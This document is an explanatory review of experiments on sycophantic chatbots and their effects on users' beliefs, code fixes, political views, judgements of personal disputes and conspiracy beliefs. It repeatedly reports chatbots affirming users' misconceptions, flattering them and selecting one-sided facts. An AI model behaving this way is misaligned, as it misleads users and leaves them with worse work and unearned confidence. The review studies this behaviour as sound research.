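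Bo and colleagues suggest that heavy users are better at prompting and checking, but the estimate comes from splitting an already small class. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether training in AI literacy and prompting reduced the effects of sycophancy. They had 60 people make survival rankings alone and then reach a final decision with an AI assistant. They conclude that these skills alone may not be enough to keep an assistant's advice independent of the user's opinion.

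The students took the second quiz straight after each chat, and there was no later test. Some may have accepted a correction at first and later gone back to their old idea. No one tried to correct the students whom the agreeing chatbot had affirmed, so the experiment can't show whether their misconceptions had become harder to correct.

A belief about overfitting is also easy to give up. The students had learned the subject recently, had no obvious attachment to their guesses and wanted the program to work. Corrections may have less effect on beliefs that people care about, in which case people would lose less when a chatbot withholds a correction.

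Some corrections still failed. The correcting chatbot directly told the student who trusted the six features that the model was overfitting. The student dismissed this, ignored the suggested code and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because it had insisted that the model was overfitting.

### The same trust, with worse results

The gap was much wider in the repaired programs than in beliefs. Bo and colleagues scored each program by how well it found the high cases in new data without flagging the low ones. They set the faulty program at 0% and their own repaired version at 100%. Students averaged 49% with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% score was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

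Scores with the agreeing chatbot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 63 points. Agreement didn't clearly add errors to students' beliefs, but the average score was so low and the spread so wide that some students must have added errors to their code.

One student's first question about the wine program contained a misconception. The agreeing chatbot confirmed it and supplied code unrelated to the real fault. The student thought this meant they were on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying and failing to get the code to run. Afterwards, the student said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

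Bo and colleagues went through the sessions step by step and classed an episode as over-reliance when a student brought a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed it and the student acted on it. Students spent significantly more of their time over-relying with the agreeing chatbot than with the correcting one. Part of that result follows from the definition, because the correcting chatbot seldom confirmed mistaken ideas.

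Students raised misconceptions and followed advice at similar rates with both chatbots. They apparently did not trust the agreeing chatbot more for agreeing with them, so the outcome depended on how the chatbot responded to a mistaken idea.

Unlike Chandra and colleagues' simulated users, the students could also get evidence that didn't come from the chatbot, by rerunning the program and checking its scores. That evidently wasn't enough to correct their misconceptions, perhaps because a novice who sees a bad score can't tell which of many possible causes produced it.

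### What the students noticed

After both tasks, Bo and colleagues asked each student to describe any differences between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 mentioned something like sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Another five noticed a difference but attributed it to something else, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. The other twelve, half of the students, noticed no difference. The paper's figure of 71% who missed the sycophancy combines these last two groups.

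The students' ratings show the same partial awareness. They rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, felt more engaged with it, and thought they had improved the program more with it. But they rated the two chatbots about the same on helpfulness, reliability, enjoyment, and whether the chatbot had made them more confident in their own ideas.

Some students sensed that one session had gone worse and blamed themselves. One thought the agreeing chatbot had done badly because their own questions were uninformed, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Both explanations are sensible, but either would lead a user to try to ask better questions while still trusting the answers.

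Knowing about sycophancy didn't reliably help students notice it. Twelve students said they had seen chatbots in everyday life contradict themselves to keep agreeing. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, only four of those twelve were among the seven who spotted sycophancy in the experiment. The warned user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues looks for flattery in every reply, but these students were busy with a hard problem and weren't looking for it.

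A few students said they treat a gushing tone as a warning sign, but this wouldn't help them notice when a chatbot accepts a mistaken idea without praise. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but was impossible to spot in this task. Because novices lack that knowledge, they are the least able to notice when a chatbot hasn't corrected them, even though they need correction most.

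The sessions may understate how observant users are. Most students exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with each chatbot, and several recalled small differences once the interviewer pressed them. Someone who uses the same assistant for months has more time to learn its habits. On the other hand, these students had just used a correcting chatbot on a similar problem, while most users have no second assistant to compare with.

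## Experiments on opinions and personal disputes

Bo and colleagues could mark the students' programs on whether they found the high earners and the good wines. Most experiments on agreeable chatbots use questions with no agreed correct answer. Participants chat about gun control, a four-day working week or a quarrel from their own lives. Researchers measure how far their opinions move, but they can't mark a change, such as stronger support for gun control, as an error.

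These experiments therefore bear on false claims only indirectly. Among other things, they measure attitude extremity, or how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale. Suppose one person rates their support for gun control at 70 out of 100 and another at 30, and after chatting with an agreeable chatbot they move to 73 and 27. Average support is still 50, but the average distance from the middle has grown from 20 points to 23. If the question had a right answer, one of them would have moved toward it and the other away.

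These experiments also measure confidence, which attitude researchers often call certainty. Batista and Griffiths could check whether extra confidence was justified in their number puzzle, but researchers can't check this for opinions about abortion.

If a chatbot's agreement makes people surer of their views on healthcare, it plausibly also makes them surer of false claims, such as the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains. The size of the effect may differ, though. Political views often matter to people's friends and to their identity, so a short chat should change them less than it changes a stray misconception. But a false claim, unlike most political preferences, can run into contrary evidence at any time.

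### Political views after an agreeable chat

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after a short chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group's chatbot was instructed to validate and affirm the participant's view, and the second group's to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives. The third group used GPT-4o with no added instructions, and the control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats.

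The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The work was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

According to the figures Iyer quotes, the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The change in extremity is small, roughly the difference between 70 and 73 on a hundred-point scale, but it came from one brief conversation about a subject most Americans have heard argued many times.

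The disagreeable chatbot shifted the extremity of people's views about as much as the agreeable one did, but in the opposite direction. It lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the chat about pets, and Rathje and colleagues report that it also lowered certainty. People who talked to the disagreeable chatbot therefore ended up about 5 points less extreme than those who talked to the agreeable one.

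The default GPT-4o did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the preprint more cautiously than its abstract does, saying that standard models had no effect and that chatbots instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. This suggests that the effect did not appear in every comparison.

After talking with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were also more inclined to think themselves better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of the preprint's findings, this one comes closest to showing an error in people's beliefs. A few minutes of agreement about immigration gives people almost no evidence about how empathetic they are compared with others, so on average their self-ratings had no good reason to rise. An individual's new rating might still be accurate, since some people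 are more empathetic than average.

#### Biased when it disagrees

Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Both had instructions to take a side, and differed only in whose side they took. People who try to watch for bias may therefore be most wary of the chatbot that could correct them.

People can still recognise agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. The gap was almost as large for uncritical agreement alone, but only about half a standard deviation for excitement. That questionnaire asked directly about agreement and flattery, however. When an interviewer asked students in the programming experiment an open question, half had noticed no difference between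 their two chatbots. People can probably see that a chatbot agrees with them a great deal and still take the agreement as a sign that it is fair, because they think their own view is the fair one.

### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic reply usually contains both supporting facts and approval, so the first two experiments couldn't show which of them influenced people. In the third, Rathje and colleagues dropped the default chatbot and used two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots. One version of each gave facts for its side, while the other validated or disagreed with the participant's view without giving facts.

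For example, the validating version might tell a supporter of universal healthcare that they have clearly thought hard about people who can't afford treatment. The version with facts might tell them that the United States spends more per person on healthcare than countries with universal coverage. A disagreeable version with facts might bring up long waits for surgery in some of those countries.

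When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked with the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked with the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots gave no facts, so the choice of facts changed people's opinions. People's enjoyment depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

The 6-point gap between the two fact-giving chatbots doesn't show how much each one changed extremity. Supporting facts could have raised it by 3 points and opposing facts lowered it by 3, or supporting facts could have had no effect and opposing facts lowered it by 6. The even split is more likely, because each chatbot differed from the pet group in the first experiment. The groups in the third experiment were also fairly small, roughly 240 people each if they were equal in size, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of validation.

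The result fits the number game, where a chatbot misled people just by choosing which true examples to show them. It also suggests that if someone believes the ten percent myth, a chatbot that calls them a deep thinker probably does less harm than one that lists five studies to support it.

#### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, separated the content of a chatbot's arguments from its manner in a different way. They had 616 people in Britain rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism has not gone far enough or has gone too far. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough in one group and that it has gone too far in another, and gave it no position to defend in a third. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their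 own views.

Each chatbot with an assigned position moved people toward that position, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved people in the pro-feminist direction. The researchers then used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check each transcript for sycophancy by the chatbot, and found it in nearly every conversation. Sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, but it affected how people experienced the conversation.

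This is weak evidence that a flattering manner affects enjoyment and not opinion. When nearly every conversation is sycophantic, there are few others to compare them with, so an association would be hard to find even if it existed. Frantzi and colleagues also count a chatbot as sycophantic if it disagrees in substance but softens its objections so much that the user's position goes effectively unchallenged. Their result is therefore mostly about tone and tact, and provides little evidence about what happens when a chatbot endorses a claim outright.

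The opinion change in the group with no assigned position matters more for ordinary use. A default assistant has leanings, so it may reinforce one user's opinion and challenge another's. An experiment that averages over both users could find no change in extremity even though the assistant had changed both users' opinions.

### Who was in the right

Cheng and colleagues come a little closer to using questions with known correct answers. In the version of their study that *Science* published in March 2026, they report three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. Two used four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, readers of the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, without knowing the readers' verdict, and read a reply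 that either affirmed their conduct or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

All participants rated how far they were in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, ratings were 2.04 points (62%) higher after the affirming reply than after the disapproving one. Those figures imply an average of about 3.3 after disapproval, leaning toward being in the wrong, and about 5.3 after affirmation, leaning toward being in the right. The difference was 1.53 points in the second experiment and 1.04 in the live chats. Affirmation also made people less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval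 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

The effects were largest in the experiments with made-up situations. People who imagine someone else's quarrel have little invested in it and know only the details they are given, so a single reply can easily change their judgement. People in the live chats knew the whole history of their quarrel and cared about it, and their judgements shifted about half as much. Their results are a better guide to ordinary use, but their experiment has no independent judgement of who was wrong, because nobody heard the other side. The experiments with made-up situations have the best evidence on that question.

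The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, the same kind of omission as in the political chats. A user can end up with a worse understanding of a quarrel even if everything the chatbot said was true.

Neither a neutral style nor the belief that an AI had written the reply protected people from the influence of affirmation. In one experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human style and half a neutral, machine-like one, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt. In another, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as objective, and participants often described the affirming chatbot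 with words such as "fair" and "honest".

None of these experiments included a group that received no advice, so the source of the gap is unknown. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval. People who describe their own quarrel presumably start out thinking they were mostly right. In the live chats, the average after disapproval works out to only about 4.2, close to the middle of the scale. The gap may have arisen because the disapproving chatbot talked many people out of this belief, while the affirming one left it unchanged.

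That distinction may matter less to someone who wants honest advice. Cheng and colleagues matched the rate at which the affirming chatbot in the live chats endorsed users' conduct to that of leading commercial systems. They also found that eleven such systems affirmed the writer in an average of 51% of the Reddit cases where human readers had condemned the writer. The gap between the two groups is therefore a fair estimate of what people lose when an ordinary assistant sides with them where a franker one would not.

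The live chats lasted one session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* covers five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One of the studies followed a representative American sample for three weeks. In these studies, sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and shifted how they approached their closest relationships. These outcomes concern how people feel about their friends and families, so they don't show whether a mistaken belief would also build up over three weeks.

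### An assistant told to put accuracy first

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) appears to contradict these findings. The study used four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The first was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, push back on errors and change its position only for a good reason. The second was the default model. The third, which was mildly sycophantic, had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. The fourth, which was strongly sycophantic, had to agree even against its own knowledge.

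The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, each version gave an answer, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different one. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test with no user pushing back, all four versions scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions had changed whether the model kept its answers under pressure, not its underlying knowledge.

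Then 200 Americans each used one of the four versions to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their opinion and their confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Accepted user's framing | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
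|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 20.3% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 50.5% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first two columns come from the automated tests and the last three from the discussions with people. Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, and average confidence rose by 0.38 of a point. Neither result differed significantly between versions.

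Naveed and Fain did find that confidence was more likely to fall after a discussion with the accuracy-first version than with the default one. After adjusting for topic and starting opinion, they estimated that the odds were about five times as high, with a wide confidence interval of 1.9 to 13.6. If the groups were equal in size, only about five discussions with the default version ended in lower confidence. The overall test for differences among the four versions also fell just short of significance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

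The strongly sycophantic version produced more than twice as many falls in confidence as the default, although it should have produced the fewest if agreement protects confidence. Perhaps some people grew suspicious of a chatbot that agreed with everything, or perhaps the default group's figure was low by chance. Either way, the result is weak evidence that an accurate assistant makes people doubt themselves. The proposals also have no right answer, so nobody can tell whether the people who lost confidence had been overconfident.

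The automated tests concern false claims much more directly than the discussions. They show how easily a default model can give up a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. But the tests had no human participants, and the simulated user was more stubborn than many real users. Naveed and Fain point out that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't say whether people who saw both a more accurate and a less accurate answer would prefer the less accurate one.

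### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how Naveed and Fain scored change. Their main count includes movement in either direction. If an agreeable chatbot made 37 out of 100 people more extreme and a challenging one made 37 out of 100 more moderate, the count would be the same for both. Rathje and colleagues measured movement away from the middle, which would distinguish the two cases.

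The share of discussions in which an opinion moved away from neutral, which is closer to their measure, was 28.3% with the default version and 19.0% with the accuracy-first version. About three quarters of the changes with the default version made opinions stronger, compared with about half with the accuracy-first version. This difference is in the direction expected from the political experiments. However, Naveed and Fain report these shares only as a description, and chance could produce a gap of about 9 points in groups this small.

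The sample size alone could hide the effect. With roughly 150 discussions per version, the margin of error on a difference in the share of changed opinions is about 11 percentage points either way, and somewhat more because each person took part in three discussions. The five-point scale makes the problem worse, because a participant who would move from 70 to 73 on a finer scale will usually tick the same box twice. The increase Iyer reports, 2.68% of the full scale, comes to about 0.11 of a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or one person in nine moving by one step. The study could measure an average difference between two versions only to within about 0.2 of a point, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as the one in the political chats.

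Naveed and Fain found one clear difference in opinions. Compared with the default group, people who talked with the accuracy-first version moved toward disagreeing with the proposals. All three proposals call for a new rule or standard, and a critical chatbot might raise drawbacks and exceptions. The researchers caution that the shift does not necessarily mean that people's views became more moderate or more correct. It would mean that the chatbot was moderating their views if most participants started out in favour.

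It is harder to tell whether the choice of topics mattered. Many Americans have settled views on abortion and guns, and fewer feel strongly about the four-day week. People should therefore have changed their views more on the milder topics, so topics alone don't easily explain why only the political experiments found an effect. Topics could still matter because a supporter and an opponent of gun control need very different facts, which gives a sycophantic chatbot plenty of opportunity to pick facts that favour one side. It may have less opportunity with a ban on plastics if nearly everyone already supports it.

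#### When the default already agrees

The default version of GPT-5.4-mini matched the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of answers on three tests where a neutral model would score 50%. This may explain why the two sycophantic versions had no more effect than the default, which was already agreeable before the instructions made it more so. It doesn't explain why participants in the accuracy-first group changed their opinions just as often. The scoring and the small sample are better explanations for that.

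Naveed and Fain also had no group that chatted about something else, so they can't show whether the default version made opinions more extreme. In the gun control experiment, the default GPT-4o did not make opinions more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence on this point, from 1,500 people who each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. Their default chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's initial leaning than one that didn't, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones overall.

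Even so, people who had talked with it made less polarised choices than people who had talked with no one. Those leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted the opposite.

Their explanation is that the chatbot also supplied useful information. A reply with eight points in favour of the user's leaning and five against would be about as lopsided as those in the experiment. The user may have thought of most of the eight already, while the five could be new, so a biased reply can still leave someone with a more balanced set of arguments than before. The more sycophantic version, which favoured supporting arguments by 59 percentage points instead of 29, weakened this moderating effect but did not significantly polarise choices compared with no chat.

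This is reassuring about ordinary decisions but less so about false beliefs. Participants had just read about each task and had only begun to lean one way. Someone with a long-held misconception may never ask a question that brings out the five points against it. On many of these decisions, a chatbot can also agree with the user's leaning and mention its drawbacks in the same reply, whereas a reply that affirms the ten percent myth leaves out the one point that matters, which is that the myth is false.

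### What users prefer

If people like chatbots that agree with them, companies have a reason to keep supplying such chatbots. Rathje and colleagues found that participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk with them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiment with warm and neutral replies and in the live chats, people also trusted the affirming AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) states that users prefer the sycophantic models. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, however, each person saw only one kind of reply, so the preference is a difference between two groups' ratings, and no participant chose between the two kinds.

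The discussions about plastics and the working week give similar results for disagreement. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the default. When asked, with an incentive to answer honestly, whether they wanted to use the same chatbot for a later decision, people showed slightly less demand for the extra-sycophantic one, though that evidence is weaker.

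These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies that found a preference for sycophancy compared it with disagreement, while those that found none compared it with a default assistant that was already agreeable. People seem to dislike a chatbot that contradicts them, but they don't seem to want more flattery than current products give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. If so, companies would have little to gain from making models more sycophantic, but they might lose some approval by making them less so.

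How much approval they would lose depends on what people object to. The accuracy-first version had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and push back directly, so participants may have disliked its curt tone rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate the two. They also had 198 other people revise emails with feedback from the same four versions. The accuracy-first version led people to add more text than the mildly sycophantic one did, but the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably, so users had little visible benefit from the blunter assistant.

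Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer tone made no difference to what people concluded about their quarrels, so a friendly correction may work as well as a cold one. But it is difficult to build a model that stays friendly and still corrects users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that extra training for warmth made models more likely to endorse a user's incorrect belief. The training raised their errors by 11 percentage points when users stated such a belief, and by 12.1 points when users also expressed emotion.

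However, a chatbot can change people's opinions even when they rate it poorly. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot before discussing an issue online with another person. Those whose chatbot opposed their opinion trusted it less and rated the conversation lower than people with other chatbots did, but their opinions shifted more.

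## The 2024 experiment that lowered conspiracy beliefs, and its 2026 correction

Most chatbots in the opinion experiments argued about questions with no agreed answer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories. The paper is the best-known evidence that a chatbot can correct a false belief people already hold.

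A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Many psychologists have argued that such theories meet a need for control or certainty. If so, we would expect believers to mostly ignore evidence against them. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people may believe the moon landings were staged for different reasons, so a leaflet that addresses one person's reasons may not address the other's. A language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

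### Stating a theory and arguing about it

Costello and colleagues ran two studies with paid American volunteers from an online survey panel. In the first, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, condensed each description into a one-sentence claim. Participants rated the claim from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded people who named no conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or received an inaccurate summary. In the second study, they asked about conspiracy theories more gently. They also blocked pasting to make it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their answers.

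The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue. They told the chatbot to "very effectively persuade" people to stop believing the theory, using simple language and starting from each person's own reasoning. The chatbot received the participant's claim, rating and written reasons, so its first reply could address that person's evidence. It could not search the web. The conversation lasted three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, but the chatbot's replies often ran to hundreds of words, so it could present a lot of evidence. Participants then rated the same claim again.

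The control group had three rounds of conversation with the same model about American health care, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. In the pet conversations, the chatbot had instructions to disagree with the participant. Results didn't differ significantly between the three topics, which suggests that arguing with a chatbot about an unrelated topic isn't enough to lower belief in a conspiracy theory.

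In an article that the Slovenian magazine *Monitor* ran as *Kako razbiti teorije zarote* ("How to break up conspiracy theories"), Costello, Pennycook and Rand describe the chatbot's reply to a common claim about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Believers point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel, and conclude that the planes can't have brought down the World Trade Center. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel can't melt steel. It then cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, which says jet fuel burns hot enough to rob steel of more than half its strength, more than enough to bring down such a tower. If the chatbot had only agreed about the melting, it would have supported the theory with a true statement.

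In *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), Justin Dollman describes a whole conversation with DebunkBot, a public website that the researchers set up with almost the same instructions as in the experiment. He argued that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory, mainly because the first outbreak was close to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The chatbot said it was natural to question such coincidences, then argued against a leak. It also acknowledged his distrust of large organisations and his doubts about scientists' impartiality. Dollman found it friendly but evasive. It gave its most convincing answer only when he asked, about three quarters of the way through, for the most damaging piece of evidence against a leak. He concluded that the chatbot spent too much time responding to the believer's points and too little raising its own.

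His choice of topic also shows a weakness in the instructions. The chatbot had to argue against conspiracy theories about the virus's origin, which scientists still dispute, as well as clearly false claims such as that the moon landing was faked.

### How far belief fell

The 2024 manuscript gives these results:

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before the debunking dialogue | 83.6 | 80.7 |
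| Fall after the debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall after the control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between groups, adjusted for starting belief | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |

The 95% confidence intervals are 13.8 to 19.7 points in the first study and 10.1 to 14.7 in the second. Because the researchers kept only people who had rated their theory at 50 or more, some ratings would have been unusually high by chance and would tend to drop the second time even without any argument. This drift was small in the control groups.

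Another worry was that writing out the reasons for a belief might itself change how people rate it. Participants in the first study had rated 15 popular conspiracy theories before describing their own, and 303 of them described one that closely matched a theory on the list. Measured against those earlier ratings, the debunking dialogue still lowered these participants' belief by 12.0 points more than the control conversation did.

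#### Most people still believed

The 20% fall in the first study is the drop in average belief, not the share of people who gave up their theory. The average rating went from about 84 to about 66, on a scale where 50 means "uncertain" and 75 means "probably true". The Decoder pointed out that this is still a high level of belief. After the debunking dialogue, nearly three quarters of participants still rated their theory at 50 or higher. The other 27.4% rated it below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

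The average also doesn't show how much individuals differed. It would be the same if everyone dropped by 18 points or if 27% of people dropped by 66 points and the rest didn't change. Dollman's analysis of visitors to the DebunkBot website suggests a mixture. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% hadn't changed and 17% were more certain. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before the conversation and 100 after.

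Those visitors are a poor sample of conspiracy believers in general. They were mostly white, highly educated and Democratic, and about a third of the people who finished withheld their data. Some were probably joking, since the site invites people to test their beliefs against an AI. There was also no control group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot made the 17% more certain.

#### Beliefs that matter to people

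The programming students were not very attached to their ideas about overfitting, so their results didn't show whether corrections also work on beliefs that people care about. Costello and colleagues found that corrections do work on such beliefs, but less well. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control conversation did. That is less than half the overall effect in either study, and the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect in this group could be tiny.

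The dialogue did better with people who believed nearly all of the 15 popular theories, lowering their belief by 9.1 points. It also worked on politically charged subjects, lowering belief by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. People who trusted AI and public institutions more tended to change their minds more. Someone who thinks the government and technology companies are part of a conspiracy has a reason to discount what a chatbot says about it.

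### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and again after two months. Average belief in the debunking group had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval extending about 2.3 points in either direction.

About 16% of participants missed the follow-up at ten days and 32% missed the one at two months, with almost identical rates in the two groups. The dropouts in the debunking group had started with similar levels of belief to those who stayed, but they may still have been the ones whose beliefs had returned. To check, the researchers assumed that missing participants had gone all the way back to their starting belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. The manuscript puts the missing share at 14% for this check, well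 below the dropout at two months. If 32% had gone back completely, an effect of 16.8 points would still be about 11.

The two-month follow-up is much stronger evidence of a lasting change than most studies of agreeable chatbots provide, because those measured beliefs only straight after the chat. During the two months, at least some participants presumably encountered their old theory again. But the chatbot had given them reasons and facts they could remember, so the effect of a few agreeable replies may not last as long.

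### Other theories, including true ones

Debunking one theory also slightly lowered belief in others. Across the popular theories that participants hadn't discussed, average belief fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Many participants had never believed most of these theories, which left little room for a fall. Among theories that a participant had rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points after debunking and 3.3 after the control conversation. This difference of about 6 points is the better estimate of the effect on other theories, and it was still 5.3 points after two months.

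The researchers included three true conspiracies, one involving the tobacco industry, in the list of popular theories so they could also measure how well participants told true theories from false ones. This ability improved by 1.5 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, just short of statistical significance (p = .056). The spillover may therefore partly reflect a general suspicion that extends to true claims.

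A few participants in the second study named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The chatbot had instructions to talk them out of it as well. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the confidence interval runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. These participants made up only 1.2% of the sample, fewer than twenty people, which is too few to establish that chatbots can only argue people out of false beliefs.

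The chatbot's claims were mostly accurate. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a set of representative conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias in them. If those claims were a random sample, the real share of false claims could still be as high as about 2%. As the number game showed, true statements can also mislead if someone selects them to support one side. We can therefore infer from the ratings that the chatbot rarely invented evidence, but we learn less about whether it gave a balanced account of disputed subjects like the origin of COVID-19.

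### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In February 2026, the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them.

The authors had learned that some values in the paper were hard to reproduce from its public data. They then found that their analysis code didn't apply the screening rules as the paper described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset (Phelan, 2026, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*).

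If the screening rules exclude people who rated their theory below 50 but the code lets some of them in, the average can change even though every answer is genuine. The participant counts in the accepted manuscript were already inconsistent. The abstract gives 2,190 believers, but the samples in the methods section, 774 and 1,553, add up to 2,327.

The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The journal was still evaluating the new analysis at that point, so these claims rested on the authors' word.

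On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the paper's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After proper screening, the first study has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. The main analyses use the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the revised summary also keeps the claims that the effect lasted two months, spread to other theories and occurred among people with deeply held beliefs.

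After the correction, the first study had 26 fewer people than in the 2024 manuscript, and the second had 207 fewer, or 13% of its sample. The 2024 estimates, such as the 16.8 points and the 27.4% who fell below the midpoint, come from the old samples, so their corrected values may differ somewhat. This is unlikely to matter for the main effect, whose confidence intervals were far from zero, but it could matter for borderline results, such as the effect on people who considered their theory extremely important.

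The archive now includes a deidentified record for each screened participant, and a companion package contains the code and a list of corrections, so outsiders can check the new numbers. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that the episode shows why journals should reproduce a paper's results from its data and code before accepting it.

### New experiments

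Nyhan also said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth. This is more reassuring than a corrected dataset, because experiments with new participants aren't affected by the original's screening mistakes or stray rows. But Retraction Watch gives no figures for these experiments, so it isn't clear how closely the effect sizes matched.

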